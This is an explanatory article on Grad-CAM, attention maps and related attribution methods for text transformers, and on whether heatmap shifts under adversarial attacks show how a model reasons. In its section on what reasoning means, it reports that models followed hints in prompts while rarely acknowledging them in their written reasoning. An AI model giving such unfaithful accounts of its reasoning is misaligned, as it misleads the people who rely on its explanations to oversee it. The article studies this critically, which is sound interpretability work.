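# Grad-CAM and attention heatmaps on text transformers: do token-level shifts under attack show how a model reasons?

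## What a token heatmap shows and what it is asked to prove

A token heatmap colours each token in a text by a score that represents its importance to one of a language model's outputs, such as the label a classifier gave to a film review or the next word of a chatbot's answer. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes as units. Researchers compute the scores from quantities inside the model. When they study attacks on language models, they often print heatmaps of the original and attacked texts side by side and read the difference as a change in the model's reasoning.

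### How a transformer gets from tokens to a score

Transformers are the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a series of additions. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to the vector at every position. The running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a feedforward network works on each position separately.

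For every position, a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ comes from comparing the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and the sum runs over all positions that $i$ has access to. This formula is a softmax. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of position $i$ add up to 1. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then forms the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. So the value vector $v_j$ is the information that position $j$ passes to position $i$, scaled by the attention weight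 $a_{ij}$.

Models differ in how they use the vectors from the last layer. In a decoder model, such as those of the GPT and Llama families, each position has access only to itself and to earlier positions. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In BERT, which Google released in 2018 and many attack studies use, every position has access to the whole text. For classification, BERT's input starts with a special token that stands for no word. A small classifier takes the final vector at that position and produces one logit per class, for instance "positive" and "negative".

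### Attention maps and gradient-based maps

An attention map is the easiest heatmap to make, because the model already computes attention weights. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads each. For a review of twenty tokens, that model produces 144 tables of 400 weights, or 57,600 numbers, but the heatmap shows only twenty. Whoever draws it has to choose a layer, choose one head or average over several, and choose which token's row of weights to show. This is usually the classification token in BERT, or the token in the last position in a decoder model.

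A gradient-based map starts from the model's output, with a single number to explain. This target score is usually the logit of one class or of one next token. The gradient of the target score with respect to a token's embedding gives the rate at which the score would change if the embedding changed slightly. An embedding has hundreds of entries or more, and the gradient has just as many, so there are several ways to reduce them to one number per token. Ferrando and colleagues list two common ones: the length of the gradient vector, and the product of gradient and embedding, summed over the entries. These can give very different results. If an embedding had only two entries, 0.5 and −1, and the gradient were 2 and 1, the token would get a high score of about 2.24 from the gradient's length but a score of 1 − 1 = 0 from the summed product.

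An attention map is the same whether one wants to explain the logit for "positive" or "negative", because it does not depend on a target score. A gradient-based map generally differs between the two. Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, weights internal activations by the gradient of the target score and sums them. On transformers, researchers often use the same name for gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight.

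### Attacks on text

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to alter the output while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BERT model trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The model correctly labels the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labels it positive when "film" is changed to "films".

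Jin and colleagues require an altered text $X_{adv}$ to satisfy $F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X)$ and $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$. The model's output $F$ must change, while the similarity between the two texts stays at or above a threshold $\epsilon$. They also want human readers to give the altered text the original label, and the text to look natural.

Many published attacks change the meaning of the text. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two well-known word-swapping attacks preserved meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that they propose. One attack had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. When they tightened the constraints on the first attack, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*,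 examined four word-swapping attacks and judged that between 96% and 99% of the cases did not preserve the meaning. If an attack changes what a review means, the model may be right to change its answer, and the heatmaps from before and after the attack are for reviews with different meanings.

### A before-and-after figure

Some attacks change the order of the input rather than its words. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reorder a table's rows and columns without changing any cell. In their illustrated example, the table lists sports competitions, and the question is which one had the largest average match attendance. From the original table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, correctly answers "State of Origin series", with 62,202 spectators. Given the reordered table, it copies out many of the cells and never gives the right answer.

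Dong and colleagues then measured the middle layers' attention weights from the generated answer's tokens to the table's tokens, and summed them by cell. After the reordering, the weight fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032 on the cell with the correct competition, and from 0.0082 to 0.0025 on the cell with 62,202. The highest weights were now on unrelated rows, including the Women's National Basketball League. The researchers call this qualitative evidence, and suggest that the reordering had misdirected the model's "internal evidence retrieval" rather than only changing how it worded its output at the end.

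Figures of this type are common outside text too. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) includes one for a single recording given to an audio model. It subtracts the clean attention map from the attacked one and shows increases in red and decreases in blue. *XSPA* (2026) has pairs of Grad-CAM maps for images, in which compact peaks on the main object break up into weaker, scattered ones. The paper calls this an "attention shift", although the maps don't show attention weights. The term is convenient for any difference between the heatmaps of a clean and an attacked input, as long as the kind of map is specified each time.

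### What "reasoning" can mean

The claim "the attack changed the model's reasoning" is ambiguous. It may refer to input influence, or which parts of the input affected the output. In the table example, this would be how much the answer depended on the cell with 62,202.

The speaker may instead mean the internal computation, including which heads and feedforward networks produced the answer and by what steps. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpretability, distinguishes this from input influence because knowing what a model used does not reveal how the model processed it. A model that adds two numbers and a model that multiplies them depend on the same two tokens, so a heatmap that marks those tokens is consistent with either. Attention weights are part of the internal computation, so an attention map shows some of it, but the map leaves out the value vectors, the feedforward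 networks and usually most of the layers.

Many models also write out their reasoning before giving an answer. In the table example, Llama's written reasoning began with a step to filter out rows with missing values. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues collect evidence that this text often does not match the model's internal computation. In one group of experiments, the prompt hinted at an answer. The models usually chose the hinted answer and wrote a derivation for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, acknowledged the hint in only about 25% and 39% of cases, respectively. A heatmap over the input does not record the written reasoning, and an attack can change either one without changing the other.

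### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can look right and be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, which for a heatmap means the degree to which the scores reflect what influenced the output. (Research on hallucination also uses "faithfulness" for the agreement of an output with the user's input, which is a different matter.)

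Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that a heatmap can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model. The system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps contain no information about which tokens the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from any test of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation.

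A reader who knows that an attack made the model answer wrongly expects the colour to have moved off the relevant words. If it has, the map seems plausible, but matching the reader's expectation is not evidence that the map is faithful to the model's reasoning.

No test measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring it as an open problem, since the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method may be faithful enough for one model and task but not for another. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 23.5% said they either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

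### The four claims

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a heatmap as a set of testable claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others. A pair of heatmaps involves more such claims. Concluding that an attack misled the model by drawing it away from the relevant words requires all four of the claims that follow, while reporting only that the attention weights differed between two inputs requires none of them.

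1. The map measures influence. In the clean run and in the attacked run alike, tokens with high scores affected the target score more than tokens with low scores did. In the table example, the cell with 62,202 must really have mattered more to the correct answer than to the failed one.

2. The difference exceeds ordinary variation. Almost any edit to a text changes the numbers inside a transformer, so two maps will rarely match exactly. The shift under attack has to be larger than the shift under a control edit, which is a change of the same size and kind that leaves the answer as it was. For the table, that would be another reordering, after which the model still names the State of Origin series.

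3. The shift caused the changed answer. An edit could change the heatmap and the answer by separate routes, with neither responsible for the other. If the shift was the cause, then putting the original attention pattern back into the attacked run should bring back the original answer, or at least move the target score towards it.

4. The case is typical. A printed figure holds one pair of inputs or a handful, while the conclusion usually concerns the attack as such. The same shift has to appear across many successful attacks, including those that nobody picked for the figure.

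## Computing Grad-CAM on a text transformer

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 to explain convolutional neural networks, then the usual design for image recognition. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM merges the channels of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, into a single grid, which becomes the heatmap. Text transformers have no such grid, so applying Grad-CAM to one requires choosing a substitute.

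### The original formula

Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(u,v)$, and let $y$ be the target score, such as the logit for "dog". Each channel gets a weight, which is the average gradient of the target score over the channel's $H \times W$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The weighted channels then add up to the heatmap:

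$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the map shows only positions that count towards the class. If a layer had two channels with weights 2 and −1, a position with values 3 and 1 would score 5. A position with values 1 and 4 would score −2, which ReLU would replace with zero.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names two assumptions behind the formula: each grid position corresponds to a region of the image, and each channel represents a visual pattern with its own meaning. Convolutional networks roughly satisfy both. Each filter covers a small neighbourhood, and the network applies the same filter everywhere. One weight per channel is therefore a fair summary, since fur that counts towards "dog" in one corner will probably count towards it in another.

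The nearest equivalent in a text transformer is the table of vectors at some layer, with $N$ tokens as rows and $D$ hidden dimensions as columns ($D$ is 768 in the base version of BERT). If $h_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of the vector at position $i$, the formula becomes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{ik}}, \qquad s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_{ik}\Big)$$

The sum over $k$ is a dot product between a token's vector and the average gradient. It can be computed whether or not individual hidden dimensions mean anything. But it uses the average gradient in place of the separate gradients at all $N$ positions, which can make the token scores badly wrong. Suppose the target score rises with the first dimension at one token, falls equally with it at another, and depends on nothing else. The average gradient is then zero, so both tokens score zero even though the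 output depends on both.

The rows are also a problem. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) points out that after a transformer layer, each vector depends on the whole input. A heatmap prints the score $s_i$ under the word "film", but the score belongs to the vector at that position, which may hold a good deal of information about the neighbouring words.

### The choices behind one heatmap

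Stating only "We used Grad-CAM" leaves at least seven choices unspecified. The first is which tensor, or array of internal numbers, is used in place of the channels. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in every layer: the normalised vectors that enter the attention heads, the attention weights, the heads' outputs, the normalised vectors that enter the feedforward network, that network's output, and the residual stream after it. A map computed from the attention weights describes connections between tokens, while a map from any of the other five describes the contents of vectors. The popular software library pytorch-grad-cam commonly uses the vectors that enter the attention heads.

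The next choice is the layer. Late layers are closer to the answer, but attention has mixed the tokens more thoroughly by then. Wall and colleagues made maps of one photograph of a terrier from every layer of an image transformer. Maps from the middle layers often highlighted the dog more convincingly than the map from the last layer, and some maps looked almost inverted, highlighting the area around the dog instead.

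The target score also has to be specified exactly. It may be the logit of the predicted class, the logit of the correct class, or a probability. In a classifier with a single logit, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit, so at 99% confidence it is about a hundred times smaller. With several classes, the gradient of a probability also includes the gradients of the other classes' logits, which can change its pattern as well as its size. For generated text, one has to specify which token's logit is used and at which step.

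Pooling is the averaging of gradients over positions. Instead of averaging over all tokens, some implementations take only the gradient at the classification token, and others skip pooling and multiply each activation by its own gradient. Hou and Castanon do the latter, and still call it Grad-CAM:

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{ik}}\, h_{ik}\Big)$$

At the embeddings, before the first layer, this calculation gives the product of gradient and embedding from the previous section, with negative totals set to zero.

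If the tensor comes from attention, there is one table per head, and the result depends on whether ReLU is applied before or after adding the heads. If two heads give a token 3 and −2, adding first gives 1, while applying ReLU to each head first gives 3.

BERT's input contains the classification token, separators, and padding that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Most methods delete the scores of these special tokens before drawing the map. This is sensible for display, but it can hide that the special tokens had most of the total score.

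Finally, the ReLU removes evidence against the target class, so a word that lowers the logit for "positive" looks the same on the map as a word with no effect. This matters in an attack study because an attack may work by adding evidence against the original answer, which the map would not show.

### How a token without influence gets a high score

Some combinations of these choices produce scores unrelated to influence. For example, if a BERT classifier's output depends only on the final vector at the classification token, the gradient with respect to the last layer's output is zero at every other position, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) observe in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

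Suppose a text has three words with the final vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the gradient at the classification token is (1, 0). Pooled over all four positions, the gradient is

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(1,0)+(0,0)+(0,0)+(0,0)\big] = (0.25,\ 0)$$

The three words score 0.5, 0 and 0.25. The software rescales the colours to the highest score, so the first word gets full colour and the third gets half. But replacing all three words' vectors with random numbers would not change the logit. The scores only measure how far each word's vector points in the direction that would raise the logit if the vector were in the classification token's position.

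Using the classification token's gradient without pooling gives 2, 0 and 1, which looks the same after rescaling. Pooling over only the three words, without the classification token, makes all the weights zero and the map blank. The blank map is the correct result here, though it may look like a bug. Wall and colleagues saw nearly blank maps of this kind in the last layer of their image model. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient also gives zero for every word.

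The simplest remedy is to use the vectors that enter the last layer's attention heads, because the classification token still gathers information from them. Another is to change the classifier. Lee (2022), in *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection*, averaged BERT's final vectors over all tokens and put one linear layer on top. If $w_k$ is that layer's weight for dimension $k$, the score of the token at position $i$ is $\sum_k w_k h_{ik}$, and the class logit is exactly the average of the token scores plus a constant. Lee trained the model on about 36,000 news articles and coloured the top 10% of words in some examples. Formal phrases stood out in the real articles, and informal words and punctuation marks stood out in the fake ones. However, each score belongs to a position in the last layer, where the vectors already mix information from different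 tokens.

Decoder models have the same problem. The logit for the next token depends only on the final vector at the last position, so the final vectors of all earlier tokens have zero gradient.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradient-weighted attention takes the attention weights as the tensor. For text, a clear version is Grad-SAM, which Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, built for BERT. For a model with $L$ layers of $M$ heads and a text of $N$ tokens, the score of token $j$ is

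$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^{lm}_{ij}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a^{lm}_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $a^{lm}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $m$ of layer $l$. A token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and more attention to it would raise the target score. Barkan and colleagues exclude the classification, separator and padding tokens from the ranking.

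In the usual layout, each row of the matrix holds the attention that a token *gives*, but their paper uses the row for the attention that the token *receives*. Applying the paper's instruction to sum over rows to a matrix in the usual layout will therefore rank tokens by the wrong quantity.

Barkan and colleagues found that many of BERT's attention weights are close to zero and have negative gradients. Each product of weight and gradient is tiny, but together they can outweigh the few large positive ones. The ReLU prevents this by setting negative gradients to zero. For instance, a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5 contributes 0.30, while forty weights of 0.02 with gradients of −0.5 contribute −0.40 in total. The token's score is −0.10 without the ReLU and 0.30 with it.

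They tested Grad-SAM on classifying sentiment in film reviews (SST and IMDB), classifying news articles by topic (AG News), and judging whether an answer to a question about a passage is true (MultiRC). In one test they kept only the top-ranked 20% of tokens, or 30% for IMDB, and masked the rest. With Grad-SAM's ranking, BERT's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.921 on AG News and 0.949 on IMDB, against 0.942 and 0.957 with the full text. The product of attention and gradient without the ReLU scored 0.778 and 0.743, while the gradient with the ReLU but without attention scored 0.911 and 0.946. Grad-SAM also scored highest on SST and MultiRC, where the version without attention scored 0.819 and 0.657. So the ReLU accounts for most of the improvement, and multiplying by the attention weight adds little.

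A second test masked the top-ranked 20% of tokens and measured the average drop in accuracy, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A larger drop means the masked tokens mattered more to the model's accuracy.

| Ranking by | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the classification token | 0.165 | **0.177** | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Attention, all layers and heads | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
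| Gradient of attention | 0.072 | 0.109 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| Gradient of attention, with ReLU | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient, no ReLU | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| Grad-SAM | **0.195** | 0.140 | **0.065** | **0.122** |

Barkan and colleagues conclude that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods, but on AG News plain attention from the classification token did clearly better, at 0.177 against 0.140. Some of Grad-SAM's leads are also very small, such as 0.002 on MultiRC, which could easily be noise. The table gives no error bars.

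### Why attention times gradient approximates a removal

There is a better argument for the product than its test scores. Treat the target score $y$ as a function of one attention weight $a$, with all the other weights in that layer fixed. For a small change $\delta$,

$$y(a+\delta) \approx y(a) + \delta\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Removing the entry means setting the weight to zero, so $\delta = -a$, and the loss in the target score is

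$$y(a) - y(0) \approx a\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

The product therefore estimates how much the target score would fall if this one connection in this head were removed. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it uses the slope and ignores any curvature.

The gradient also brings in the value vector, which an attention map leaves out. A head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$, where $W$ is the head's output matrix. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to that addition, the chain rule gives

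$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \big(a_{ij} W v_j\big)$$

The term in brackets is the vector the head moved from $j$ to $i$. Its dot product with $g_i$ measures how much it raised the target score. A token can receive an attention weight of 0.9 and still score zero if the vector it passes on is zero or points in a direction that doesn't affect the target score.

The estimate would be exact if everything after the head were linear, which it isn't. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) warns that gradients measure local sensitivity, which need not match causal contribution, and that they can vanish or saturate. Saturation means the output has levelled off. For example, if $y = 1 - e^{-10a}$ and $a = 0.5$, the slope is about 0.067, so the product predicts that setting $a$ to zero would lower $y$ by 0.034. It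 actually lowers $y$ by 0.993. The map would therefore show almost nothing for a connection that the model depends on almost entirely.

Adding up several entries causes a different error. If the target score is $y = 10\,a_1 a_2$, with weights $a_1 = 0.4$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, then $y = 2$. Removing either connection lowers the target score by 2, which matches the gradient times the weight for each. These two values add up to 4, but removing both connections lowers the target score by only 2.

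The softmax makes each position's attention weights add up to 1, but the gradient in the formula treats the weights as independent. In the previous section's example, three tokens had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token were removed, the other weights would rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose all three tokens pass on the same information, worth 2 points of the target score per unit of attention. The product gives the first token 1.34, but deleting it would leave the score unchanged because the other two tokens would supply the same 2 points.

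Removing one attention entry is also a much smaller intervention than removing a word, because a word passes information through many heads and layers. Suppose information from "dull" moves to the position of "film" in one layer, then to the classification token in the next. Grad-SAM attributes the first step to "dull" and the second to "film", although "film" only passed on information from "dull".

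### Tracing scores back to the words

Chefer and colleagues address this with relevance propagation. The method assigns a relevance of 1 to the logit of the chosen class, then works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. In layers that multiply their input by learned weights, the rule counts only positive contributions.

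Relevance propagation needs correcting at two operations in a transformer. The first is the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream, where a proportional split can produce very large relevances that cancel out. If the two numbers are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues add a normalisation step that changes these to about 0.502 and 0.498, keeping the total at 1. The second is the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, where the plain rule gives each factor the full relevance and so doubles the total. The same normalisation corrects this.

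At the end of this pass, every attention weight has a relevance as well as a gradient. For each layer $b$, the method multiplies the two entry by entry, keeps the positive products, averages them over the heads and adds the identity matrix $I$. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}$$

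Layer 1 is the one nearest the output, and the heatmap is the classification token's row of $C$. The matrix product multiplies the entries along each path through the layers. If the classification token's entry for "film" is 0.5 in the last layer, and the entry for "dull" in the "film" row is 0.4 in the layer below, "dull" receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by this route. "Film" keeps its 0.5 because the identity matrix represents the information that stays in place. "Dull", which supplied the information, now gets some credit, but still less than "film", which passed it on.

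On film reviews, the top-ranked tokens from Chefer and colleagues' method matched the passages that people had marked as reasons for the label better than any rival method's did. This is evidence of plausibility, as the previous section used the term. Chefer and colleagues note that one rival method benefited from highlighting both positive and negative words, because the annotators had marked whole sentences. The evidence for faithfulness comes from images. Chefer and colleagues erased the highest-ranked pixels first and computed the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The area was 17.0 for their method, 24.0 for raw attention and 34.1 for Grad-CAM.

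The "Grad-CAM" in that comparison is one particular adaptation. To avoid the zero gradients in the final vectors, Chefer and colleagues used the last layer's attention weights and treated the heads as channels. Each head gets one weight, its average gradient over the tokens:

$$\alpha_m = \operatorname{mean}_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a^{m}_{\mathrm{cls},j}}, \qquad s_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m\, a^{m}_{\mathrm{cls},j}\Big)$$

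They call this the best way they found to apply the method. On text, it often highlighted evidence for the opposite class. Averaging gradients within a head can cause this reversal. For example, if a head gives "dull" a weight of 0.6 and "charming" 0.4, and the gradients of the logit for "positive" are −1 and 3, the average gradient is 1. "Dull" then scores 0.6 and "charming" 0.4, so "dull" appears to be the main reason for a positive verdict. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient instead gives −0.6 for "dull", which ReLU sets to zero, and 1.2 for "charming". A claim that some method "beats Grad-CAM" on transformers may well refer to this head-averaged version, and in that case it is little evidence that the method beats gradient-weighted attention of the Grad-SAM type.

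Hou and Castanon use a different method to map scores back to the input words. BERT and similar models learn by guessing masked words, using a language-model head that converts a final vector into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon apply this head to the vectors of a middle layer to estimate which input words each vector now represents, then divide each position's gradient-times-activation score among those words accordingly.

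Suppose the two positions in the text "big dog" score 3 and 1. The head maps the vector at the first position to probabilities of 0.7 for "big" and 0.2 for "dog", and the vector at the second position to 0.1 and 0.8. "Big" then gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2, and "dog" gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The remaining 0.1 at each position belongs to words outside the text and isn't counted.

They tested this on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On film-review sentences, they hid tokens step by step and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The decoded map from layer 7 scored 0.609, against 0.713 for the same formula applied to the embeddings and 0.770 for a random order. On AG News, their best layer scored 0.739 and the embeddings scored 0.804, but a much slower method based on repeated masking did better than both, at 0.567.

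These figures come from the layers that scored best on the same tests, so they partly reflect selection. The method also relies on the conjecture that a head trained on the last layer's vectors gives sensible results for the middle layers of a model that has since had further training. It produces one score per distinct word, so it can't tell two occurrences of a word apart and is unsuitable for studying an attack that alters only one of them.

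### Decoder models

The methods so far come from BERT-style classifiers. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, adapted the idea to decoder models, producing one heatmap for each generated token. They approximate the next token's logit as a sum of contributions from the attention output of every layer at the last position, and approximate each contribution as linear. In one layer, the score of token $i$ is

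$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_c}$$

Here $f$ is the layer's contribution to the logit, $o_c$ is entry $c$ of the attention output at the last position, $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight from the last position to token $i$, and $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of token $i$'s value vector. By the chain rule, $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to $\lambda_i$. So the formula is again gradient-weighted attention, limited to the last position's row, and the first-order argument applies with the same exceptions.

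Huang and Chan then replace the softmax with a rescaling of the query-key products to the range from 0 to 1, because softmax weights tend to be concentrated on a few tokens, which makes the maps sparse. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The resulting map is fuller, but it describes weights that the model never used. It is also sensitive to outliers. If an attack adds a fourth token with a score of −2, the softmax weights of the first three hardly change, but the rescaled ones become 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

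Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on a Llama model and a Mistral model, using five datasets and two masking-based metrics of faithfulness. It had the highest average on both metrics for Llama and on one for Mistral. On the other metric for Mistral, random scores beat it on all five datasets, averaging 0.548 against 0.491. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its dependence over more of the context, so random masking does more damage. But random scores also had the second-highest average on both metrics for Llama, ahead of every established method in the comparison. Either those methods explain these models poorly or the metrics do not measure faithfulness well, and the results do not show which.

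### How often papers explain their version

With so many versions in use, a heatmap means little unless its makers specify which one they used. Wall and colleagues checked for this in an August 2026 audit of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only methods made for convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did. Another 18 cited such work without stating that they had followed it, 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, and 13 cited nothing on the method.

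The missing details matter because each choice multiplies the number of possible maps. Wall and colleagues count "well over 100" plausible maps of the same image and class for one standard vision transformer. Twelve layers, six tensors and two ways of weighting the gradients already make 144. Researchers may try a few and publish the most convincing one without intending to mislead, but readers cannot tell how many others there were or what they looked like.

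The audit covers only vision, so its percentages can't be used as estimates for papers on text. Most of the choices it lists still apply, because that vision transformer has nearly the same design as BERT, including the twelve layers and the classification token. Anyone computing Grad-CAM on text also has to choose the tensor, layer, target score and pooling method, and decide how to treat heads and special tokens and whether to apply ReLU. Text doesn't require arranging patch scores in a grid and enlarging it to the size of the image.

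Text adds a complication because a word may consist of several tokens. Chefer and colleagues found that BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite labels. A heatmap has to show the pieces separately or combine them by adding, averaging or taking the largest score, and these methods give different results. For a BERT classifier, a sufficient caption might read: "Gradient-weighted attention for the logit of 'positive', over all 12 layers and 12 heads; negative gradients set to zero; scores summed over the attention each token receives; classification and separator tokens omitted; word pieces added together."

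## Whether attention weights explain predictions: the experiments and the replies

Some attack figures, like the one for the reordered sports table, show attention weights without gradients. Four papers from 2019 tested whether such weights explain a model's predictions, and their titles suggest opposite conclusions. Their results are partly dated, since three of the four papers contained no experiments on transformers, but researchers still cite them to argue for and against attention maps of large language models.

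### The models in the dispute

Most of the experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that transformers have since replaced. It processes a text one token at a time, once forwards and once backwards, and produces a vector $h_i$ at each position, called a hidden state. The network carries information along the text, so the hidden state at "film" may also hold information about any other word. A single attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_i$, and an output layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

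$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the output layer's learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The attention weights add up to 1, as in a transformer, but there is only one set of them, and the output layer receives only the weighted sum. Drawing the heatmap therefore requires no choice of layer or head.

### Agreement with other importance scores

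In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs to judge film reviews, sort news articles, detect diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answer questions about a passage, among other tasks. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should rank the tokens in much the same order as other measures of importance. They compared it with the size of the gradient of the output with respect to each token, holding the attention weights fixed, and with the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output after deleting the token.

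They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The table gives the average τ for each class in six two-class tasks.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
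|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes (absent or present) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

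The averaging model has no recurrent part, so it processes each word separately before attention averages the results. Its attention weights agree with the gradients far better than the BiLSTM's do. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the BiLSTM's agreement is weak because it mixes the words before the attention layer.

"Attention is not Explanation" concedes that Kendall's τ has a weakness here. In a review of 179 tokens, most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter, and their order is close to arbitrary. The paper replies that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores. It leaves open the possibility that attention and the other measures agree about the top few tokens. This is a considerable gap, because readers of a heatmap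 look mostly at those tokens.

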